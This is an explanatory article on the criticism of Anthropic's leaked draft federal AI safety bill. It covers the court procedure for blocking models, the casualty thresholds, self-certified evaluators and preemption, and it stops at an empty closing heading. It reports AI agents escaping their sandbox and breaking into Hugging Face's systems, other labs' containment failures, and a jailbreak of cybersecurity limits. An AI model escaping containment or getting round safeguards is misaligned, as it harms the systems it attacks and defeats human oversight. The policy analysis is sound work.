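# Who objected to Anthropic's draft federal AI safety bill, and why

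## How the draft was written, circulated and leaked

In 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, drafted a federal AI safety bill and shared it privately with some congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Criticism began that weekend, much of it from people who had long wanted Congress to regulate companies like Anthropic.

They were interested partly because of how Anthropic describes itself. Hashim (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company has always presented itself as the AI developer that puts safety first and will push for tough rules even against its own interests. For years it has argued that building leading models gives it influence in Washington, which it can use to argue for policies strong enough to address the worst risks. The draft showed which policies Anthropic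 was using that influence to seek.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and only a few large developers can afford to build one. Legislators usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and often add a test based on the developer's revenue or spending.

A discussion draft is a bill in full legal language that no member of Congress has yet introduced. LawAI, a legal think tank, explains that such drafts are meant to start a conversation and draw comments. Members of Congress write them, and so do companies and interest groups, which give them to congressional offices hoping a member will use the wording. Anthropic's text was a discussion draft. It had no legal force, and Politico named no member who planned to introduce it.

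Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Illinois, for example, requires developers of frontier models to undergo outside audits. If Congress passed its own audit law with a preemption clause, Illinois could no longer enforce its rule, even if the federal rule were weaker. Congress could instead set a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed, rather than a ceiling, which forbids them to go further. The choice has practical consequences because California and New York also have laws on frontier models.

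### The proposals of June and July 2026

On 4 June 2026, before Anthropic circulated its draft, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill called the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign on to a bill that preempted state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had persuaded her to support the bill.

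Their text ran to 269 pages and also dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the part on frontier models would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to a federal centre for AI standards, and hire outside organisations licensed by that centre to audit them twice a year. The text would also bar states, for three years, from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the text within hours.

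Six days later, on 10 June, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei argued the executive order on AI that President Trump had recently signed should go further and require testing for the most serious risks.

The Framework is a policy paper in two parts (Anthropic, 2026). The first sets out duties for developers, and the second proposes public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. The duties would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous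 AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as companies that meet these criteria.

Anthropic based the duties on four "enumerated risks": biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI systems, and the automation of research in ways that could speed up or worsen the other three. Developers would have to test for each risk, and publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a significantly more capable model, they would also publish a "system card", a report on its capabilities and test results. Every six months, they would publish an assessment of the risk that remained after their safeguards. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models and safety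 practices, would review the developer's risk assessment and publish its own opinion. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

Anthropic was much less definite about the power to stop a dangerous model. It wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter such models, and then listed options. A government agency might fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer had corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The agency might act directly or have to sue. Anthropic invited policymakers to combine these options. The draft bill had to settle what the policy paper left open, and much of the later argument is about how it did so.

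The Framework was firmer about preemption. Anthropic wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the Framework, and that even then it should override states only on the specific functions it has chosen to take over. Critics in October could therefore compare the draft with a standard the company had published four months earlier.

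Obernolte and Trahan introduced their own bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It grew out of the frontier-model part of their June text and had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, including Obernolte and Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. Nearly everyone who later judged Anthropic's draft compared it with this bill.

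The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets its computing line at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in Anthropic's Framework, and sorts developers by size:

- A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it does.
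- A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A licensed independent evaluator must also assess whether its plan, its practices and its safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would write the licensing rules for evaluators and the minimum requirements for developers' plans, and would review those requirements at least once a year. Politico reports that the government could also stop the deployment of risky models, and that the bill would preempt some state AI laws. Its sponsors present a single national standard as one of its main benefits. Some safety advocates preferred the bill to Anthropic's draft, but both include preemption.

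### A summer of incidents

The politics of AI safety shifted between the introduction of the FRONTIER Act and the leak. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said in Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Over the summer, the leading developers disclosed several cases in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had hacked or probed websites and platforms. None of the reported cases appears to have caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

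Over the summer, the Trump administration imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and company executives. Hashim thinks this experience influenced the draft.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Senators Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat), Ted Cruz (a Republican) and John Thune (the Republican majority leader) were already preparing their own AI safety bill. Her sources thought it was the only such bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

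### From private circulation to publication

The fullest account of the draft's origin is a statement that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, posted after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces it at length. Cimino wrote that the company had been promoting the Framework for months and that federal policymakers wanted to know what it would look like as a bill. The draft translated the Framework's ideas into legislative language. It left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because some ideas, such as those in a later essay by Amodei on pacing AI development, were too new for the company to have worked out whether or how to legislate them.

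Cimino said Anthropic had shared the text with "a small number of congressional offices" already working on these issues. The company has not said how many offices or which ones, and Politico's report did not identify them.

The date the draft began circulating is also unclear. A company spokesperson said that Anthropic had been advocating "since June", but that refers to the proposals in the Framework, not to circulating a bill. The only firm clue is the date of the leaked text's last edit, which Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, gives as 29 September. If that is right, this version circulated for at most seventeen days before Politico published it. Earlier versions may have gone out sooner, and Cimino spoke of "a version" reaching the press. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and one of the draft's harshest critics, believed Anthropic was offering the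 text "as late as September", and criticized the company for this because the summer's incidents were public by then.

Politico's story appeared on Friday 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it relied on a copy of the draft and three unnamed people with knowledge of the effort. Nobody has said publicly who passed the copy on. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) noted that Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft. A spokesperson defended the bill, saying that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and that these were "sensible policies" on which Congress should act.

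### What the draft would do

The main provisions, as the reports that worked from the text describe them, are these:

- Who is covered: developers of models above a computing line of 10^25 operations, with a revenue test of $500 million. Both numbers match the Framework.
- What developers must do: write a safety framework, issue a transparency report on each new frontier model, tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers.
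- Who evaluates: independent evaluators that register with Commerce and examine the developer and its models periodically. The developer may pay them, provided the payment does not depend on the result. They have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent enumerated risk.
- Who may block a model: a federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the request of Commerce, for 45 days, and only where the model poses an imminent risk above a fixed threshold of deaths, injuries or damage. No other federal department or official may suspend a model under the draft.
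- What happens to state law: the draft preempts some state rules on public disclosure of risk, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It leaves child safety and civil rights laws alone.

The draft's duties to publish, report and protect whistleblowers also appear in the Obernolte-Trahan proposals, which borrowed heavily from the state laws. Its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, matches the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic says it took the figures from California law. The disputes concern the last three items on the list, where Anthropic had to turn the Framework's options into a single rule. It chose to have blocking go through the courts, and it chose registration for evaluators, although the Framework had suggested exploring a licensing system for them.

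### What critics liked

Hashim, whose article otherwise attacks the draft throughout, says it makes "meaningful improvements" over the FRONTIER Act in how it handles three areas: security at AI companies, containment failure, and automated AI research and development.

Security here means protecting a model against theft or tampering. Even thorough testing and safeguards do little good if someone copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer's published plan to describe how it secures its weights. In the Framework, from which the draft derives, Anthropic goes much further, calling for a security programme that covers the whole development environment and guards against both insiders and outside attackers. The programme would include regular simulated break-ins, whose findings would go to the government.

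Containment failure occurs when a model gets out of the environment its developer meant to keep it in. Before the summer of 2026 a legislator might have thought this a remote possibility, but the incident Houchin described was a recent example.

Automated AI research and development is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The worry is that it could speed up progress so much that safety testing and government oversight fall behind. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of human control, but it does not mention automated research. Anthropic's draft does address it, though apparently not as a reason to block a model. Politico listed a biological weapon, a model that evades its developer's controls, and a cyberattack as grounds for blocking, but not automated research,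 which is the fourth risk listed in the Framework.

These substantive additions count against reading the draft as simply the FRONTIER Act without its hard parts. Hashim thought the draft's weaknesses on evaluators and on blocking outweighed the additions.

### The first weekend

The full text soon circulated online, and specialists went through it clause by clause. Safety advocates, who work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, mostly from outside the AI companies, responded first. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of LawAI discussed the rules for evaluators, and Mowshowitz published a long commentary on the Saturday.

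Legislators also objected, and their opinion mattered especially because the draft needed votes in Congress and would take some powers away from the states. Others in Anthropic's industry in Silicon Valley criticized the draft too, and had their own reasons to distrust a bill written by one of the industry's largest companies.

By Tuesday 20 October, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) was describing Anthropic as on the defensive after long being seen as the safety-minded company. By then, Cimino had conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it.

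## When and how the government could block a model

Under Anthropic's draft, the federal government could stop a frontier model only if the Department of Commerce persuaded a judge to issue an order. Critics objected that this requirement and its conditions would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

### From an evaluator's finding to a judge's order

The procedure would run like this:

1. An independent evaluator finishes an assessment and finds that a model poses an imminent enumerated risk. It has 72 hours to tell Commerce.
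2. Commerce decides whether to act. If it does, it petitions a federal court in Washington, D.C., and explains in detail why the model is dangerous. Hashim notes that Commerce must make this case itself, separately from anything the evaluator has said.
3. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluator.
4. The judge must also consider the harm an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public.
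5. If Commerce wins, the order stops the release or use of the model for 45 days.

The 72 hours start when the evaluator completes its assessment, so an evaluator that noticed something alarming halfway through would face no deadline until it finished. Commerce might hear sooner from the developer, which would have its own duty to report critical safety incidents, although Anthropic's June Framework allowed 15 days for those reports.

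A court that decides a question without deference considers it afresh and gives no special weight to an agency's view. Judges reviewing agency decisions usually ask whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably, and they tend to accept scientific judgments that it has explained. Suppose Commerce's scientists conclude that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the developer's scientists reply that its safeguards would prevent this. Ordinarily, the judge would give a lot of weight to a well-reasoned explanation from Commerce. Under the draft, the judge would have to decide which scientists were right, and the developer would know more about the model than anyone else in the courtroom.

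In the Framework, Anthropic had suggested a different role for the evaluator. One option would have let an agency act only on specific violations, never on its own assessment of risk. An evaluator's finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with its safeguards in place, would have counted as a violation. So would a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a developer's failure to give the evaluator enough time or access.

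The draft's blocking power is narrower. An evaluator's finding alerts Commerce, which must then itself prove the danger. The power also applies only to imminent catastrophe, so Commerce could not use it against a developer that had only withheld information from its evaluator.

The draft bars every federal body except Commerce from suspending a model, so Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* concluded that Commerce would effectively be the only agency able to stop one. The draft would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

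### The risk threshold and its origin

To block a model, Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a model escaping its developer's control, or a cyberattack, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the biological weapon condition covers both creating and releasing one.

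The figures come from SB 53, California's law on frontier models. When Anthropic endorsed that law, it said developers would publish safety frameworks and face "monetary penalties" for breaking the commitments in them. In such a law, a high threshold mostly limits what a company has to plan for and write about. In Anthropic's draft, the same figures determine whether the government may stop a model. Commerce could not use this procedure to block a model that it expected to cause forty deaths and $500 million in damage.

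The word "imminent" makes it even harder for the government to block a model. The Framework defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk and recommended following SB 53's definition. A material risk is large enough to matter but may be some way off. In the earlier example, the model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen poses a material risk as soon as it is available. But the attack might need months of laboratory work by someone nobody has identified, so a judge could reasonably find that the risk was not imminent. By the time investigators found the laboratory, blocking the model might do little good because the attacker would already have the instructions.

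Requiring imminence makes some sense, because almost any very capable model poses some material risk, and a government that had to show nothing more could try to block any model it disliked. An emergency order also comes before anyone has fully tested the evidence, so it is reasonable to keep such orders for emergencies. However, the draft has no slower route for a danger that is serious but not yet imminent.

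The figures set how severe the possible harm must be, but not how likely. A judge would have to infer the required likelihood from the words "foreseeable" and "imminent". A 1% chance of killing 100,000 people amounts to 1,000 deaths on average, far more than a near certainty of killing 60, yet the second would fit the wording more easily.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

Mowshowitz thought the complaints about a high threshold were valid and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, according to LawAI (2026), OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures of their own. Public accounts of the Hugging Face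 breach contain no damage estimate and no reports of deaths or injuries.

OpenAI is easily large enough for the draft to cover it. If the draft had been law, Commerce could have argued that OpenAI's agents got out of the company's control, which is one of the three permitted sources of risk. The agents then broke into another company's systems, which looks like a cyberattack as well.

Foreseeability depends on what Commerce knew beforehand. Before July, Commerce would have needed test results suggesting that these agents could escape. After the breach, OpenAI could hardly have called a second escape unforeseeable.

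Imminence would have been harder to prove. The danger was present while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, but Commerce would have had to learn of it, write a detailed petition and get before a judge in that time. Afterwards, Commerce would have had to argue that the same agents were about to break in again. OpenAI could have replied that it had repaired the sandbox. It might also have argued that an internal test is not a "use" of the model that a court could stop.

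The petition would probably have failed on the size of the harm. The test concerns risk, so Commerce would not have had to show that anyone had already lost a billion dollars. It could have argued that many companies download models from Hugging Face, and that an agent able to tamper with those files could spread malicious code to all of them. Losses could plausibly reach a billion dollars that way, but the argument rests on several assumptions, and a judge who gave no weight to Commerce's expertise would want evidence for each one.

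A real escape by a leading developer's agents, followed by a break-in, would probably not have been enough for a block. The main reason to want a blocking power is to act on warnings, and this was about as clear a warning as a regulator could hope to get before a disaster. The result can still be defended, because the known damage was limited and an investigation or a fine might be more sensible than taking a model away from its users.

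Mowshowitz described the thresholds as an old compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and industry, which wanted them higher. Opponents of a lower threshold used to win arguments by imagining all the minor mishaps it might cover. He thought the summer's incidents had shifted the balance, because people could now argue about actual cases.

Cimino, replying for Anthropic, said that the threshold did not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. But he also wrote that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible, though he did not propose a new figure.

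### What the government did in 2026

Anthropic had an obvious reason to want the government to go through a judge before blocking its models. In the months before the leak, the Trump administration had twice acted against the company first and left the legal arguments for later.

The first dispute was with the Department of Defense. Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a version of Claude without some of Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic refused. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Soon afterwards he designated the company a "supply chain risk". The government also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military.

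Anthropic sued in California and won a preliminary injunction in March. In August, as Techdirt reported, the court decided most of the claims in the company's favour. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, had denied it a fair process beforehand, and had acted arbitrarily. The court said that the department was free to choose another supplier, but that the broad measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". It issued a permanent injunction and cancelled the designation.

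The second dispute concerned the models themselves. In June, Anthropic widely released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5, which it had restricted to a small group of users because of its cyber capabilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reported on 12 June, the same week, that both models were down. The Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence before foreign nationals could use either model. In response, Anthropic disabled both for all its customers.

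The government was apparently concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's account, as summarised in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the method might have let users get past limits on certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

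Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, defended the decision to members of Congress. According to S&P Global, he declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' guardrails. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He said Commerce had acted on an evaluation of the risks, and that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation does that kind of work.

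About two weeks later, Commerce partly lifted the licence requirement, exempting named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

The government targeted OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* counted two rounds of "improvised regulation" that summer, the second over GPT-5.6. In August the White House announced a "voluntary" framework for reviewing some advanced models before release. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, wrote that the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis, or which companies took part. Allen's organisation, the advocacy group Protect Democracy, sued on 1 September to obtain the records.

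People with no stake in Anthropic's business also found this alarming. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. Noble and McSherry work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

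The dates fit the idea that these disputes shaped the draft. Anthropic published the Framework, with its open list of blocking options, two days before the models went offline. The leaked text dates from late September, a month after a federal court had sided with the company against the Pentagon. By then Anthropic had good reason to trust judges more than officials. That does not settle whether its procedure is good for the public.

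### Would a block become harder to get?

Calvin, the Encode lawyer, made two objections to the draft's procedure for blocking a model. One is that the draft tells the court to consider the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it in use.

The omission is odd because a federal court considering an ordinary preliminary injunction looks at the harm to both sides and at the public interest. The judge reaches this step only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so a defender of the draft could answer that the harm of not acting has already been considered. But then the only effect of the instruction to weigh harm to the company would be to give a judge who had found such a risk a reason to refuse the order anyway. A company whose main product earns billions of dollars a year could always show that a 45-day block would hurt it badly.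 Adding a sentence that tells the court to weigh the harm of not acting would largely fix the problem.

Calvin also objects that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to block or restrict a frontier model. Whether that is true depends on what courts and agencies can do now.

State courts can order a defendant to stop conduct that endangers the public, even if they do not expect more than fifty casualties. A state attorney general could in principle ask for such an order against an AI developer. A judge might not grant it, and a state court might struggle with the technical evidence as much as a federal one. The draft would rule out such orders when the danger is catastrophic. Calvin therefore seems to be right about the powers of courts, though nobody knows how useful the lost power would have been.

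The Fable 5 episode showed that Commerce can take a model offline with a letter, without needing a judge, an evaluator's report or an estimate of casualties. According to Just Security, the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. As Lawfare explained, a letter takes effect at once and avoids the delay of writing a public rule.

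The legal basis is shaky. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, and Lawfare found the argument for applying them here at least plausible on its face. But Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this application of the law unprecedented, because Commerce was restricting the mere use of a model.

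An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful. Under one theory, a model's outputs might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. But Commerce's letter named the models and no particular outputs. The letter may also have been aimed at outputs that did not exist yet, and Commerce's export bureau has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

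The draft's procedure is slower and far more demanding than what Commerce did in June. But the draft would also give the government an express power to stop a dangerous model in the United States, whatever the nationality of its users. The government currently has no such power that would clearly survive a legal challenge.

It also matters whether the draft leaves the export powers in place. The draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Commerce runs the export controls itself. Cimino said that the blocking procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If he is right, Calvin's objection is much weaker as applied to the federal government, because Commerce could still send another letter. But the draft would then give Anthropic little protection from the kind of treatment it received in June, since officials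 who wanted to punish a company would use export controls instead of going to court. If Cimino is wrong and a court read the bar broadly, the draft would protect companies from such abuse, but Calvin would be right about federal agencies as well. Anthropic cannot fully preserve the export powers and fully protect companies from their abuse, so a revised draft would need to specify whether the bar covers export controls.

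The FRONTIER Act would also let the government stop risky models, and it uses the same casualty and damage figures as the draft. Its advantage over the draft lies partly in the test that licensed evaluators would apply to the very largest developers. The test weighs a model's benefits against its dangers, which Calvin found the draft failed to do. Evaluators could also apply it before release, even if there is no emergency.

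Hashim concluded that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. He also noted that the House bill lacks the draft's ban on suspensions by state legislatures and courts.

### Block first or argue first?

Mowshowitz objects to more than the wording. He thinks a government facing a dangerous model should take it down first and argue about it afterwards, because frontier AI can produce mistakes that nobody can undo, including a permanent loss of human control over the future. The government can lift a block it wrongly placed on a safe model, but winning a hearing will not help if the dangerous model has by then copied itself elsewhere or somebody has used it to start an epidemic.

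Cimino had defended the court procedure by comparing it to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and the law should guard against its abuse. He accepted that the standard of proof must not be so strict that Commerce could never block a model in a real emergency.

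The comparison is partly fair, because the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal court for an order when the Secretary finds an imminent danger at a workplace and the employer will not remove it. Mowshowitz objected that workplace accidents and chemical spills are ordinary dangers, for which it makes sense to weigh harms against benefits.

He also looked up the procedure in section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which lets a court issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. He called this the same take-it-down-first approach "with a fig leaf". The order can last up to five days, which gives the employer a chance to respond while the danger is under control. The Act also sets no minimum number of victims, so a risk of death or serious physical harm to one worker is enough. If Anthropic had copied the workplace procedure closely, it would have written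 a much stronger bill.

Federal judges can also issue short-term emergency orders under their general rules of procedure, so a fast order might be possible under the draft. But Commerce would still have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and the judge would have to consider the developer's losses.

Mowshowitz also worried that the developer would choose its own evaluator, which he thought would probably be the government's only observer inside the company. Kessler's testimony that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models partly addresses this concern. But a model is much harder for an outsider to examine while it exists only on its developer's computers than once it is on sale, and a block would do the most good before release.

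Mowshowitz recognized that a mistaken block does harm. He wrote that the government already blocks first in practice, as it did with Fable 5, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that permanently damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He also saw a serious risk of abuse, especially that officials would threaten a block to get their way. He proposed a formal power to block a model immediately, with the company able to challenge the block quickly in court.

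Anthropic had already considered something very close to this. The Framework included an option to allow provisional remedies when a catastrophe was imminent, and to reverse them after a set period if a court did not uphold them. To guard against political misuse, it also suggested requiring an agency to hold all equally capable models to the same standards, and barring it from disadvantaging a developer for reasons unrelated to the risks of its models. Those rules directly address the Pentagon's conduct, and they would work just as well if the government could block a model before a court rules. Amodei had gone further in his own proposals that summer. Axios described him as wanting an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, able to block a model's release immediately and from its first day, a power the draft does not give to any agency.

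In early December, Amodei offered a new defence of going through the courts in a post answering a critic of Anthropic's record on regulation. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translated the post into Chinese in full. He gave blocking as an example of an issue on which Anthropic's position looks self-interested but, in his view, is not. He argued that requiring a uniform procedure, such as going to court, is often stricter in practice than letting the government block any model it likes, even though the latter sounds stricter. Officials who must justify their decisions tend to be more rigorous, he said, while those with unlimited power never have to follow a disciplined process and may end up approving models too easily. He acknowledged that Anthropic was not free of bias, and asked safety advocates not to dismiss such arguments without considering them.

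Amodei named no agency that had behaved this way, and the events of 2026 only partly support him. The secret August framework illustrates his fear, since nobody outside the government can tell whether its reviewers are strict or approve everything. The cases in which officials restricted Anthropic and its models point to a different danger, that officials will act too harshly and for bad reasons. Requiring officials to explain their decisions to a judge would help with both problems.

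But officials can also explain a block after imposing it. An agency that had to defend its order in court within a few days would need to have its evidence ready and would know that a judge would soon read it. Amodei has a good argument against secret and unreviewable decisions, but Mowshowitz was not asking for those. The argument also doesn't justify setting the threshold at 50 casualties or having the judge consider only the harm that a block would cause.

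## Who would evaluate the models, and who could update the rules

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would often depend on an independent evaluator to find a model's dangers before it could go to court over them. Cimino, in the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, described the aim as a request from Commerce "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". A judge who gave no special weight to Commerce or the evaluator would have good reason to ask who had done the assessment and how thorough it was. Safety advocates complained that the draft would let almost anyone evaluate the models, and that Commerce could never raise the requirements later.

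### How evaluation would work

An organisation that wanted to evaluate frontier models would register with Commerce. According to Hashim, it could certify itself, because the draft sets no standards for evaluators and requires no licence. The developer would choose its own evaluator and, Stanciuc reports, could pay it, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

Registration would give Commerce a list of organisations, but no assurance that they could do this difficult work. In the Framework, Anthropic described a proper evaluation as one in which the evaluator reads the developer's unredacted risk report, examines its most capable models, and gets answers to its questions about safeguards before publishing its opinion. To do this for both biological weapons and cyberattacks, an organisation would need specialists in each, as well as people who understand how the models work.

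The payment rule is not unusual on its own. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has almost the same rule for the yearly audit that every large developer must pay for, and that auditor needs no licence either. But the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's job is also easier than that of the licensed evaluators who judge the very largest developers, since it mostly has to check whether the developer followed its own published plan.

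### Why Bullock expects cheap audits

Bullock, the LawAI specialist, predicted that auditors would compete under the draft to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Three months earlier, in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he had made a similar argument about Illinois, whose law also has developers pay their own auditors. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but he thought these requirements too vague to prevent a race to the bottom. According to Hashim, the draft requires even less of evaluators than Illinois does.

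The argument is that developers would prefer lenient evaluators. The law would require them to get an evaluation, but a strict one would take up their engineers' time, expose their secrets and perhaps delay a release. Suppose one registered evaluator asks for three months and a version of the model with the safeguards removed, while another asks for two weeks and the company's own test results. With no standards to meet, both could call their work an evaluation, and the second would be cheaper and less trouble. If developers keep choosing the second, the first has to become less demanding or go out of business.

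The payment rule would stop a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but not from hiring a different evaluator next time, and every evaluator would know that. The Framework's criteria, which the draft largely shares, cover perhaps five companies, so an evaluator that annoyed one of them could lose a fifth of its potential customers.

Bullock was making a prediction, since the Illinois audit requirement had not yet taken effect when he wrote. But the problem is familiar from finance, where companies pay the accountants who audit them and bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. The prediction could still be wrong for AI for several reasons.

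Bullock wrote that, in a system like Illinois's, only the uncertain prospect of a later lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. If a model caused a disaster, the victims could argue that the developer was negligent in choosing the least demanding evaluator it could find. Cimino said the draft preserves state common law on liability, so developers would still face that threat.

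The threat of lawsuits would keep evaluations strict only if developers believed that victims could trace the harm to a particular model and show that a better evaluation would have prevented it. Developers would also have to be able to pay the damages. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has a lot to lose from a lawsuit over a cyberattack, but the damage from an engineered pandemic could exceed the value of any company. Once the damage exceeds what a developer can pay, a larger disaster costs it nothing more, so liability is the weakest deterrent for the worst risks that the draft covers.

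Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC* that the House's June text would have given evaluators a liability shield. But it would also have required them to hold a federal licence, and a government that can take away an evaluator's licence has less need of lawsuits to keep the evaluator careful. Anthropic's draft doesn't require a licence, so it would rely much more heavily on liability.

Reputation might help too. If customers, insurers or investors cared about the quality of an evaluation, a developer would have a reason to pay more for a respected evaluator. But outsiders would need to see enough of the evaluator's work to tell a good evaluation from a bad one. The Framework would have helped by requiring evaluators to publish their reviews and leaving them mostly free to say what they liked, apart from confidential details.

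Some evaluators also have motives other than profit. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Anthropic says it is giving a METR team "employee-like access" to assess the safety of its systems. Anthropic would therefore probably not hire the cheapest evaluator it could find. But a legal requirement matters most for developers that want to avoid scrutiny, and each of them would need to find only one undemanding evaluator.

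Good evaluators are also scarce at the moment, which gives them some power to insist on proper access and refuse clients that will not give it. Anthropic acknowledged in the Framework that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Evaluators would struggle to keep that power under self-certification, because new competitors could register easily and offer to do less for less money. Bullock's prediction therefore looks sound for reluctant developers, even if some others would choose well.

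### Anthropic's own warning

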